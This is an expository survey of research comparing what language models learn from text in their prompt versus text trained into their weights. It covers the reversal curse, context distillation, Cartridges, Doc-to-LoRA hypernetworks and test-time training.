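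This construction requires weights that turn prefix vectors into the right keys and values. The universality proofs start with weights chosen for this purpose, then show that a prompt exists for each function. Both these proofs and the negative results can be true, because the negative results are about whether a prompt for a particular function exists when the weights came from some other training. In the extreme case of a transformer whose value matrices are all zero, the prediction depends on no token except the current one.

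In Qiu and colleagues' transformer, the weights work as an interpreter and the prompt as a program. The Solomonoff mixture is similar, because it already gives some probability to every computable task. A large language model can follow written instructions for many procedures it never saw in training, so its weights also contain something like an interpreter. Neither proof shows how reliable that interpreter is or how long the prompt would have to be.

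For a transformer with a given design, changing the weights can in principle produce more functions than changing the prompt can. If you can set all the weights, you can choose any function the design allows, including the universal interpreter, though gradient descent may not find those weights.

### Counting the bits

Chlon and Huang put context and weights on a common scale, in a preprint of October 2026 that other researchers have had little time to check. Their unit is the bit. If a model gave an outcome a probability of p₀ before it received some data and p afterwards, the data saved log₂(p/p₀) bits. The average saving is then

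$$\text{gain} = \text{bits stored} + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}$$

The bits stored are the information about the outcome that the memory keeps, whether the memory is a KV cache or fine-tuned weights. Prior repair is the improvement from correcting the model's general expectations. Decoding loss is how much worse the model's actual predictions are than the best ones its memory would allow.

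In the mixture of 0.1 and 0.9 coins, one flip carries 0.32 bits of information about the next. A network trained on random coins keeps that flip in its cache, so it stores all 0.32 bits. But it predicts 0.67 when it should predict 0.82, a decoding loss of 0.085 bits that reduces the gain to 0.235. The network correctly starts at 1/2, so no prior repair is needed. If it had started at 0.8, a context showing only that heads and tails are equally common could have added up to another 0.32 bits to the gain, without any information about this particular coin. Chlon and Huang similarly explain that examples with random labels still help a language model because they correct its expectations about the format and the possible answers.

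A cache can also hold at most what fits in the context window, and a fine-tune at most the number of trained parameters times the bits in each. Chlon and Huang tested these limits on a small transformer trained to solve regression problems from examples, where they could calculate the information exactly. With a window of 16 examples, the gain from the cache levelled off at about 7 bits. The gain from full fine-tuning rose from 0.9 bits with 32 examples to 10.7 with 1,024, and overtook the cache's gain at 256 examples. When all the examples fitted in the window, no fine-tuning schedule they tried helped.

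They also trained tiny adapters that could store only 2, 4, 8 or 16 bits. With 256 examples, these gained 1.1, 1.9, 3.6 and 5.8 bits. The two smallest can never match the cache, however much data they train on, because even if they used their storage perfectly, they would gain fewer bits than the cache does.

### GPT-2 with a text in its window or in its weights

Nobody knows the exact information content of real text, but we can still compare the number of bits a model needs per token. Chlon and Huang did this with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019 with a window of 1,024 tokens. In one task, GPT-2 predicted new passages of Shakespeare, either with other passages in its context or after training on them. In the other, it received eight tokens from a passage that was already in its context or training text and had to predict the next 24.

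| Task | Fine-tuning | Bits per token, text in context | Bits per token, text in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Shakespeare, after 4 passages | one step per passage | 6.98–7.23 | 6.59–6.68 |
| New Shakespeare, after 256 passages | one step per passage | 6.80–7.13 | 5.68–5.70 |
| Recalling a 512-token passage | 1 epoch | 0.62–1.92 | 5.44–6.64 |
| Recalling a 512-token passage | 4 epochs | 0.62–1.92 | 2.91–4.46 |
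| Recalling a 512-token passage | 16 epochs | 0.62–1.92 | 0.23–0.36 |
| Recalling a 4,096-token passage | 1 epoch | 5.16–5.52 | 4.70–5.32 |
| Recalling a 4,096-token passage | 16 epochs | 5.16–5.52 | 0.30–0.39 |

The cache's poor recall of the long passage is a storage loss, because only the last 960 tokens fitted in the window. The first row is more surprising, because fine-tuning did better by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token even though all four passages fitted and the cache had lost nothing. Chlon and Huang's equation implies that GPT-2's decoding loss in context must be at least that large. The new passages were unrelated to the four in the window except in style, so Chlon and Huang attribute the shortfall to prior repair, meaning that four training steps adjusted GPT-2 to Shakespeare's English better than having the same text in context did. A newer model would probably make better use of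 its context, so the size of this gap shouldn't be taken as typical.

With the short passage, one epoch of training left recall far worse than putting the passage in the prompt did, and sixteen epochs made it better. Storage capacity can't explain the difference between the two fine-tunes, because both had the same number of trainable parameters.

In another experiment, Chlon and Huang measured how much a fixed memory would have to store to replace a prompt. The prompt was a table of four facts, each pairing a key with one of eight words, so the table held 12 bits. They ran GPT-2 on all 4,096 possible tables and calculated that its answers carried 5.14 bits about which table it had been given. The other 6.86 bits were in its cache but had no effect on the answers. Any fine-tune, adapter or shortened prompt that reproduces those answers exactly must store at least 5.14 bits about the table.

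Ordinary fine-tunes have far more room than this. The 41.9 MB LoRA adapter for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 335 million bits. A full window of 131,072 tokens holds at most 2.2 million bits, at 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of about 128,000. Even if training could use only one bit of each number in the adapter, it would have space for nine full windows of random tokens, and more of ordinary text, which is easier to compress. The limit starts to matter when one set of weights has to serve many texts at once. A full fine-tune also overwrites the numbers that hold what the model learned in pretraining, so old and new information share the same space, whereas a cache starts empty in every conversation.

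## The same facts learned in training and read from the prompt

A model can store a fact in its weights and still be unable to use it for some questions that depend on it. Researchers test for this by giving a model the same information once as training text and once in the prompt, and asking the same questions each time. The ideal predictor of coin flips gives the same answer either way, but language models often don't. Sometimes the order of the words in a sentence is enough to change the answer.

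### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". For 30 people the description always came before the name, and for another 30 the name came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The training text also covered 30 more people in both orders, in case the model could learn from them that order doesn't matter. These are the results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters:

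| Order of each fact | Trained in, asked in the same order | Trained in, asked in reverse | In the prompt, asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

After training on facts that put a name before its description, models given the description didn't even assign the correct name a higher probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in twelve fine-tuning runs on models of four sizes.

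A predictor with consistent probabilities couldn't behave like this. Suppose that 30 names are equally likely, and that each name gives its own description a probability of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the remaining 29 descriptions. Every description then has an overall probability of 1/30, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{name} \mid \text{description}) = \frac{0.9 \times 1/30}{1/30} = 0.9$$

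Such a predictor is as good backwards as forwards.

Real facts show a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they didn't know in which orders the names appeared in GPT-4's training text.

They also trained a soft prompt on one invented fact, keeping the weights of Llama-7B fixed. This fact didn't reverse either, since the name was no more likely after its own description than after descriptions of other people. The test is weak, though, because the soft prompt contained only one fact. A model that gave the same name in answer to every description would have produced the same result.

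The comparison in the table somewhat favors the prompt. The prompt contained only the relevant sentence and three worked examples of the task, whereas the fine-tuned model had to find one fact among 90.

### Whole data sets in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison fairer by putting all or a large part of the training set in the prompt. They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash by checking which of several possible answers it gave the highest probability.

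They reused Berglund and colleagues' celebrities and wrote new data sets with made-up words, so that the model couldn't know the answers from pretraining. The largest has 2,200 short articles about a hierarchy of 110 categories. The hierarchy's structure comes from real animals and objects, but the names are made up, so "dogs are a type of mammal" becomes "gruds are a type of abmes". The prompt held only an eighth of these articles, because the model did worse with longer prompts and the articles repeated many facts.

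| Test | Training set | Fine-tuning | Data in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | 3,600 sentences | near zero | near perfect |
| Made-up comparisons, reversed | 100 comparisons, each in 10 examples | worse | better, by a smaller margin |
| Made-up syllogisms | 69 examples | somewhat above chance | much better |
| Hierarchy, reversed | 2,200 articles | above chance | better |
| Hierarchy, category with one known fact | the same articles | poor | barely better |

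The first row is more extreme than it should be. The celebrity test offered four names, so random guessing would score 25%. The fine-tuned model scored near zero because it always chose names that had followed a description in training, and the correct names had never appeared in that position. It had learned which names tend to come at the end of a sentence, and this overrode whatever else it had learned.

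Lampinen, who has since moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, lectured on this research in May 2026 at Stanford's *CS25* seminar on transformers. An automatic summary of the lecture, Summify's *Distinct Modes of Generalization from Parameters and Context*, gives 99% for reversals with the data in the prompt and 26% for fine-tuning, which it labels as worse than chance. Chance on a test with four options is 25%, so the 26% may belong to a different test, and the paper's "near zero" is the safer figure for the celebrities.

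The prompt's advantage also has limits. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy from the prompt fell considerably. With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning worked better than putting the facts in the prompt on some tests, including syllogisms.

### Writing the inferences into the training data

Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to reason from context to improve its fine-tuning. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also gave it the whole data set and one article, and asked for everything it could infer from that article. They added the results to the training set before fine-tuning.

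With this augmentation, the fine-tuned model's score on reversals of the celebrity facts was close to the score with the facts in the prompt, and on several other tests fine-tuning now did better. This is probably because a model answering from its prompt has one chance to find the right chain of statements, while many chains can be written out in advance during augmentation.

Splitting each document into sentences and training on them separately also helped. If a document states a fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the second produces little error and hardly changes the weights. When the sentences are separate examples, the model can't see the first statement while predicting the second.

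The gain doesn't show that the weights had become better at reversing facts. If the model writes "B is A" from "A is B" while the text is in its context, and then trains on "B is A", the later test only checks whether it remembers a sentence like one it has seen. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested this in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two hierarchies but augmented the training data with extra inferences for only one. On the other, the augmentation gave no measurable improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

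### Combining facts that were only trained in

A model can still sometimes use a trained fact in a form other than the one in which it learned it. Out-of-context reasoning means using or combining facts that appeared in training but are absent from the prompt. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on distances between an unnamed city and well-known ones. The models could then identify the city as Paris, even though no single training example contained the answer. But the ability was unreliable in their experiments, especially in smaller models.

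Lampinen and colleagues' fine-tuned model similarly did better than chance on reversals in the hierarchy. They suggest that other facts provided an indirect route. A model that has seen "birds include eagles" can reach "eagles are a type of bird" through "eagles have wings", which also links eagles with birds. They add that this link may be an association between words rather than a logical step. Their syllogisms have the same problem, since a model that has seen "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" just because it sounds like a continuation.

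Chaudhry and colleagues tried to teach a model to reason from its stored facts. After fine-tuning it on the two hierarchies, they gave it examples of another model reasoning usefully by recalling relevant facts, asking itself questions and checking possible answers. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions about only one of the hierarchies.

At test time the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. On syllogisms about the first hierarchy, it did about as well as a model with the whole training set in its prompt. It did about as well on the second hierarchy, even though it had never practised reasoning about it. Reinforcement learning without written reasoning didn't do as well, so extra practice with the facts can't explain the result.

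Reasoning helped a lot with reversals that the model could work out indirectly from other facts. On strict reversals, which had no such indirect route, the model did better than chance but scored well below its result when the facts were in the prompt.

Strict reversals are harder because the model needs the name to recall the fact, but the name is what the question asks for. If a model learned the composer's name before the title "Abyssal Melodies" and is asked who composed it, it can guess a name, recall what that person did, and try another name if that doesn't match the question. Chaudhry and colleagues found that models often make mistakes when checking facts in this way. Recall's *Distinct Modes of Generalization from Parameters and Context* (2026), another automatic summary of the lecture, adds that listing every candidate isn't practical for large collections of facts.

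The successes with syllogisms involve only partly out-of-context reasoning. The prompt contains neither premise, but once the model has written both, they are in its context, and the last step is ordinary in-context reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues' models named the city without writing any reasoning first, which is stronger evidence that training had combined the facts.

### Where fine-tuning wins

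Reversals and syllogisms require a model to use single facts in new ways. Fine-tuning works much better when the training set has many examples of one pattern and the test has more of the same.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested this with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. A rule might replace one symbol with "9 8 7" or "8 7" with equal probability. The strings are meaningless and absent from pretraining data, so no model already knows the language. The researchers gave 18 open models (0.5 to 13 billion parameters) up to 1,024 strings, either through fine-tuning or, where they fit, in the prompt.

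The experiment tested whether a model gave valid strings a higher probability than strings made invalid by one edit. Comparing only the probabilities that the models gave to new strings wouldn't have worked, because fine-tuning and a long prompt can both shift all the probabilities without teaching the rules. The score, AUC, is the chance that a random valid string ranks above a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

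After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. Scores for learning from the prompt varied far more between models. With up to 32 strings, the average for each model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning usually scored higher than prompting on the same number of strings, and the gap grew as strings were added. Prompting scored almost as high as fine-tuning in three models of about 7 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

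The two methods were about equal on related languages, which the researchers made by changing one to five of the rules. Both did well only on the languages closest to the original, so fine-tuning's advantage was limited to the training language. When Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison with ordinary English sentence pairs, fine-tuning did generalise better to a different test set, as an earlier study had found. They suspect that some of that English data was in the models' pretraining data.

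Testing a model on a formal language removes prior knowledge of the rules, but the symbols may still be familiar from pretraining. Ghosh and colleagues wrote the same grammar with different sets of tokens and found it hardest to learn from the prompt when the tokens had barely appeared in pretraining. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the choice of tokens, perhaps because it can change how the model represents them. These results agree with the effect of nonsense names on Lampinen and colleagues' celebrity test.

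Ghosh and colleagues also compared inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to one generalisation rather than another. They measured how far the same strings were easy or hard to predict under both methods. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples rose. With few examples, roughly the same strings are hard for both methods, but the overlap tends to shrink as each method gets better at the language.

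Older evidence suggests that these biases don't depend only on whether information is in the weights or the context. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) compared generalising by a simple rule with generalising by similarity to known examples. Small transformers trained on artificial data generalised mostly by rule from information in their weights and mostly by similarity from information in their context. Models pretrained on natural language also generalised by rule from context, and larger models did so more. How a model uses its context therefore depends a good deal on how training shaped its weights.

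### When training favours one source over the other

Training can also determine whether a model uses its context at all. Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained models on sequences of handwritten characters and found that in-context learning emerged when the same character tended to recur within a sequence and when the training data had many rare characters. When the characters were few and common, the model could store their labels in its weights and ignore the context.

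Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain this with a model in which an in-weights predictor and an in-context predictor compete, and a gate favours whichever makes fewer errors. Suppose the in-weights predictor is wrong with probability 1/n for a character it has seen n times, and the in-context predictor is wrong 5% of the time. Context is the better source for the first 20 appearances, and the weights are better after that. If some characters appear thousands of times and others only a few times, both predictors stay useful. With longer training, more characters pass 20 appearances, which fits the finding that in-context learning can emerge and later fade.

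In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found a similar competition in language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned models on translation, database queries and semantic parsing (turning a request into a structured command), with a few solved examples in each training prompt, and varied only how they chose the examples.

Models fine-tuned with randomly chosen examples gradually stopped using the context. Adding a closely related example to the prompt made almost no difference to their translation quality, and they did worse with such examples than models fine-tuned without any examples. This is probably because a random sentence rarely helps with translating another one, so using the examples rarely improved the models' predictions during training.

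With the most similar examples, the models continued to use the context but learned less of the task in their weights. In most settings, they did worse when the prompt contained no similar examples. They were also somewhat more likely to copy an answer from the prompt that belonged to a different question. Malu and colleagues tested for this copying by shuffling the answers among the examples. Because that situation is unnatural, the result indicates a tendency but doesn't measure how often the error would normally occur.

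Training on a mixture of prompts worked best overall. Some prompts had random examples, some had similar ones, and some had one similar example among random ones. The models then had to learn both the task and when an example was relevant. The weakness of similar examples didn't appear on the database task, because its training set was so small that the most similar examples often weren't very similar, which made the choice nearly random.

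These results complicate any comparison of fine-tuning with prompting, because fine-tuning can change how well the model uses a prompt afterwards.

### Three explanations of the gap

One explanation is the direction of training. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so for a fact with the name first, the error that training reduces is roughly

$$L = -\log P(\text{name}) - \log P(\text{description} \mid \text{name})$$

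Answering the reversed question requires P(name | description), which isn't in the formula. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may store information about the description where the model processes the name, but that nothing leads it to store information about the name where the model processes the description.

Experiments that change the direction support this. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. For example, "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies" becomes "Abyssal Melodies composed Uriah Hawthorne". This greatly improved reversals for the same amount of computation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text. GLM scored about 80%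 on reversals and Llama 0%. The two models differ in other ways, but changing how Llama was fine-tuned raised its accuracy by about 70 points, which is better evidence that direction matters.

Direction can't explain the gap on syllogisms. "Dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded" imply "dogs are warm-blooded" without reversing either statement, but models fine-tuned on such statements did worse than models given the same statements in their prompt.

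The second explanation is that the model can compute directly with text in its context. The tokens of a question can attend to any earlier token, in either the name or the description, and can combine two statements from different places. A fact in the weights contributes only if the current activations trigger its recall. Chaudhry and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, because the gap on syllogisms nearly closed once the model learned to write its stored facts into its context. Strict reversals improved less, which is to be expected if direction also limits which facts the model can recall.

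Retrieval is a more direct test because it puts the training documents back in the prompt. *Latent learning* (2025) compares the store of documents to episodic memory in the brain, which may allow an animal to use its past experiences more flexibly. According to Recall, Lampinen described experiments in which retrieval made reversals possible even when it also returned irrelevant documents. The retrieval system in these experiments always found the relevant document, which a real one wouldn't always do.

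The third explanation, that fine-tuning uses too little data, is unlikely to account for the failure. Berglund and colleagues increased their training set to 40,000 documents with the facts in the same order, and a small GPT-3 model still scored 0% on reversals. Lampinen's lecture also covered a small model trained from scratch on 20,000 relations, with 1% of the reversals held out. According to Recall, this model could recall the relations and reverse them in context, but it couldn't produce the held-out reversals from its weights, so the failure is probably not specific to fine-tuning either.

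The amount of data does matter for learning a pattern. Besides the formal languages, Lampinen and colleagues tested an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. With few examples, putting them in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them. Adding more examples to the prompt hardly changed the results, while fine-tuning kept improving with more.

These experiments separate the effect of direction from the effect of quantity for simple reversals, and they show that syllogisms need a different explanation. They don't fully separate the effect of having text in the context from the effect of practice in using it. In pretraining, a language model gets many chances to rephrase and combine statements in its context, but few to do the same with facts it has to recall first. Chaudhry and colleagues' reinforcement learning both gave the model practice with recalled facts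 and put those facts into the context, so it can't show how much each contributed.

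## Moving information from context into weights

A model can usually do more with a document in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning on the document's text, but the prompt takes up memory in every conversation. Researchers have looked for ways to remove the prompt while keeping what the model could do with it. Their methods range from replacing the context with a smaller cache to updating the weights while the model reads.

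### A cache trained on one document

A Cartridge is a short KV cache trained by gradient descent for one document. Eyuboglu and colleagues start from the ordinary cache of the document's first p tokens, freeze the model's weights, and train the key and value vectors. The trained cache then replaces the document's full cache. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a Cartridge of 2,048 positions takes 0.27 GB, while the full cache of a 100,000-token document takes 13.1 GB.

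They first trained the vectors to predict the document's text. The model could then reproduce the document almost perfectly, with 107 times less memory than the full cache, but it answered other kinds of question badly. So they had the model write its own training data. Given a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens and a general instruction, such as "ask a question" or "request a summary", the model holds a short conversation with itself about the passage. Training then adjusts the vectors until the model with the Cartridge gives roughly the same next-token probabilities as the model with the passage in its context.

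This takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model, far longer than the model needs to read the document once. Averaged over the benchmarks, Cartridges matched the full prompt with 38.6 times less memory, which let a server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The memory saving was up to tenfold on medical records and up to a hundredfold on questions about research papers. One Cartridge was made from a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with few speakers, although the model's window holds only 128,000 tokens. Translations made with it scored 11 points higher on chrF, a measure of overlapping character sequences, than translations made with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in the prompt.

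A Cartridge's performance depends a good deal on its starting values. On the medical records, Cartridges scored 29.9% when they started from random vectors, 51.3% from the cache of random tokens, and 55.3% from the document's first tokens. Gradient descent determines a Cartridge's final values, but it works much better when it starts near values the model's weights would compute from real text.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on the same data. At about 0.6 GB, an adapter scored 4.5 chrF points lower than a Cartridge on the textbook. The difference was larger on MMLU, a general knowledge test unrelated to the textbook. Accuracy fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the adapter grew from 0.15 to 1.06 GB, but only to 54.3% as the Cartridge grew to 0.96 GB. A likely reason is that attention can give little weight to a Cartridge whose keys don't match the question, while an adapter changes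 the calculation for every token.

### Matching the model that has the context

The training target for Cartridges comes from context distillation, which trains a model without a given context to answer as it does with that context. It can change weights just as well as a cache. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the loss as

$$\min_{\theta_c}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\;\|\;p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

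Here c is the context, x is a question, and y is an answer the model generates with c in its prompt. The new weights θ_c start as a copy of the original weights θ, and training changes only θ_c. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

Suppose the context says that a meeting is on Tuesday. With it, the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.9 and "Monday" 0.1. Without it, the model gives each 0.5. The divergence is

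$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.53\ \text{bits}$$

The loss falls to zero when the new weights give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 without the context. Training on the word "Tuesday" alone would push its probability towards 1 and remove the remaining uncertainty. On the Kalamang textbook, training to match probabilities scored 33.5 chrF, compared with 24.9 for training to predict the words of the same conversations.

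In 2021, Askell and colleagues used the method to train value alignment into a model. In 2022, Snell and colleagues applied it to worked examples and written reasoning.

Results depend heavily on which questions the training uses. Charakorn and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, and divided each score by the model's score with the passage in its prompt. Training on the test question itself took 9 seconds and gave a score of 0.988. That is only an upper limit, because anyone who has both the question and the passage can put them in a prompt. With 20 questions written by another model, distillation took about two minutes and gave 0.506. With 100 questions, it took more than ten minutes and gave 0.650. The exact scores are uncertain, since another of their tests on the same benchmark gave 0.689 for 20 questions.

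A further weakness is that the model trains only on answers written with the context, so it never practises recovering from its own mistakes. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) has the model without the context write the answers, and reverses the divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\;\|\;p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big)$$

In the example, this is 0.74 bits. The loss is now largest where the trained model gives high probability to something the context makes unlikely, such as "Monday".

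*When Context Returns* (2026) reports that putting the context back can make a model trained in this way perform worse. If the information had simply moved into the weights, this should make no difference. Neither loss covers this case, because θ_c never appears together with c. The paper proposes training the model to behave the same with and without the context, which narrows the gap.

### An adapter from a single pass

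Distillation requires a new training run for every document. Doc-to-LoRA, from Sakana AI, instead trains a hypernetwork (a network that outputs another network's weights) once to predict the weight change that distillation would produce for each document.

The frozen language model reads the document and passes its activations to the hypernetwork. For each layer, eight trained queries attend to the activations of all the document's tokens and produce eight vectors. The hypernetwork turns each vector into one row of A and one column of B, giving a rank-8 LoRA adapter for the output matrix of that layer's MLP. With these adapters attached, the language model can answer questions without the document. Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork with the distillation loss on about 3.2 million texts, which took five days on eight H200 GPUs.

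On three sets of questions about long documents, with 1 again meaning the score with the document (shortened where necessary) in the prompt, the results were:

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | MultiFieldQA | QASPER | Time per document | Extra memory for the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question | 0.901 | 1.041 | 0.945 | 40–42 s | 7.7–7.8 GB |
| Distillation, 25 written questions | 0.745 | 0.528 | 0.480 | 410–465 s | 46–60 GB |
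| Distillation, 5 written questions | 0.704 | 0.419 | 0.446 | 73–87 s | 39–79 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 0.844 | 0.485 | 0.543 | 0.50–0.55 s | 3.7–4.8 GB |

Doc-to-LoRA is hundreds of times faster than distillation on 25 questions, but it scores lower on MultiFieldQA, and on two of the three benchmarks it loses about half of what the prompt provided. Training the hypernetwork uses as much GPU time as distilling roughly 8,000 of these documents with 25 questions each. The speed is therefore of little benefit to anyone with fewer documents or a different language model, since each language model needs its own hypernetwork. Charakorn and colleagues don't explain why, with Mistral-7B as the language model, every method that removed the long document scored about as low as having no document at all.

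After training on texts of at most 256 tokens, the hypernetwork can store a four-digit number hidden in a text and return it with almost perfect accuracy in texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times the language model's window. But the number always appeared in the same kind of sentence, and the question was the same in training and testing, so the adapter had to carry only one of 10,000 numbers, or about 13 bits. The test shows that the hypernetwork can pick out a known kind of fact from a long text, but it gives little evidence of how much of a document the hypernetwork can store.

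The adapters also interfere with other knowledge. When Charakorn and colleagues gave the hypernetwork an unrelated book chapter and then asked SQuAD questions, the adapted model scored 0.126, compared with 0.175 for the original model with the chapter in its prompt and 0.203 after distillation. They suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document because it was trained only on such questions.

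The activations can also come from a model that processes images. In one experiment, an adapter made from such activations let text-only Gemma sort pictures into ten classes with 75% accuracy, even though the hypernetwork had never been trained on images.

Later hypernetworks have improved on this but still don't match a model with the full context. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the adapter for all layers jointly and substantially outperforms earlier generators, but still does worse than a model with the full context. *Internalizer* (2026) extends the approach to a version of DeepSeek with 284 billion parameters and documents of up to 4,096 tokens. With the adapter, the model correctly predicts the next token of an unseen document 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without it. The test supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step. If errors were independent,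 a model with that accuracy would reproduce a 20-token sentence without a mistake about 4% of the time.

Charakorn and colleagues also tested the adapter and the document together. On two of the long-document benchmarks, the combination did slightly better than the document alone, the opposite of the effect in *When Context Returns*. They saw no such gain with short passages. The adapter may help mainly when the answer is cut off or hard to find in the prompt.

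### Training on the text while reading it

Test-time training needs no separate stage for each document, because the model takes gradient steps on its input as it goes along. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a 3-billion-parameter transformer, TTT-E2E, that can attend to only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens or so, it measures how badly it predicted them and changes its weights:

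$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Here b is the number of tokens in the batch, ℓ_t is the prediction error at token t, and η is the learning rate. A text of 128,000 tokens takes 128 steps. These steps change only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

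Ordinary training produces a W₀ that works well without further updates, but here W₀ needs to be a good starting point for gradient steps. Tandon and colleagues therefore run those steps on every training text and choose W₀ to minimise the error afterwards. In a small transformer with no attention, gradient steps from ordinarily trained weights helped only slightly, but the same steps from weights trained this way made it almost as good as one with full attention.

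At every tested length up to 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E had a lower average prediction error than a transformer with full attention, whereas the advantage of Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet shrank or disappeared in long contexts. Most of TTT-E2E's lead comes from the early part of each text. The lead is already present in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model has updated its weights, so context stored in the weights can't explain that part. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can be specialized for the tokens just ahead, because later updates will adapt them to the rest. Near the end of a long text, TTT-E2E predicts about as well as the full-attention transformer, even though it can no longer attend to most of the text. This is better evidence that the updates store something useful.

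TTT-E2E processes a 128,000-token text 2.7 times as fast as full attention. But training it is 3.4 times slower on 8,000-token texts, the length used for most of its training.

It does badly at exact recall. In the simplest test, the model has to find a pass key hidden in irrelevant text:

| Length of text | Share of the text in an 8,000-token window | Full attention | 8,000-token window only | TTT-E2E |
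|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 46% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 100% | 26% | 24% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 99% | 7% | 6% |

TTT-E2E finds the key about as often as the key would happen to be in the window, so the gradient steps seem to have stored nothing usable about it. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to compression, which leaves out details that seem irrelevant. It may also matter that the model trains on each token only once. GPT-2 needed several passes over a short text before it could recall the text as well from its weights as from its prompt. Trained numbers can hold exact text, since a Cartridge trained repeatedly on a document's raw text could reproduce it.

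How much a model can store in its weights affects more than recall. In a 24-layer model, updating only the last one or three layers wasn't enough to keep up with full attention as the context grew. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve did no better. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reduces the training in another way, by having the model select the relevant parts of the context and training only on those.

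### Memories that change at different speeds

TTT-E2E has weights that never change during use, weights that change every 1,000 tokens, and a cache that changes with every token. Other designs also store different information in parts that change at different speeds.

*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) adapts the large lookup table of trained keys and values from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) so that the table changes during a run. Comparing a query with a million keys is slow, so the 2019 design splits the query in half and compares each half with a list of about 1,000 half-keys. Every pair of half-keys stands for one entry, so searching a million entries takes about 2,000 comparisons. With a million entries, the model processed 35,700 words a second, compared with 1,200 with ordinary keys.

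In the 2019 version, training fills the table, which then stays fixed. The 2026 version reads the table the same way but also writes to it after each stretch of input. Fixed weights compute a query, a value and a gate for each token, and gradient steps change the table so that a later lookup returns approximately those values. A second loss spreads the contents over many entries. Because each lookup uses only a few values, storing a new item leaves most of the stored values unchanged, unlike writing to a single fast-weight matrix.

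Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, keep fast-changing information in a set of prompts instead of the weights. They call these prompts "fast weights", although they are ordinary text. In each training cycle, a program called GEPA has a language model criticise earlier answers and rewrite the prompts. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights for six steps, using the best four or eight prompts.

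The combined method matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in 1.4 to 3 times fewer training steps on mathematics, fact-checking and predicting the output of code. At equal scores, its predictions had moved up to 70% less from those of the original model. The difference showed when models trained on mathematics then had to learn fact-checking. A model trained with reinforcement learning alone could hardly learn it, with accuracy near zero, while one trained with the combined method learned it about as well as the original model did.

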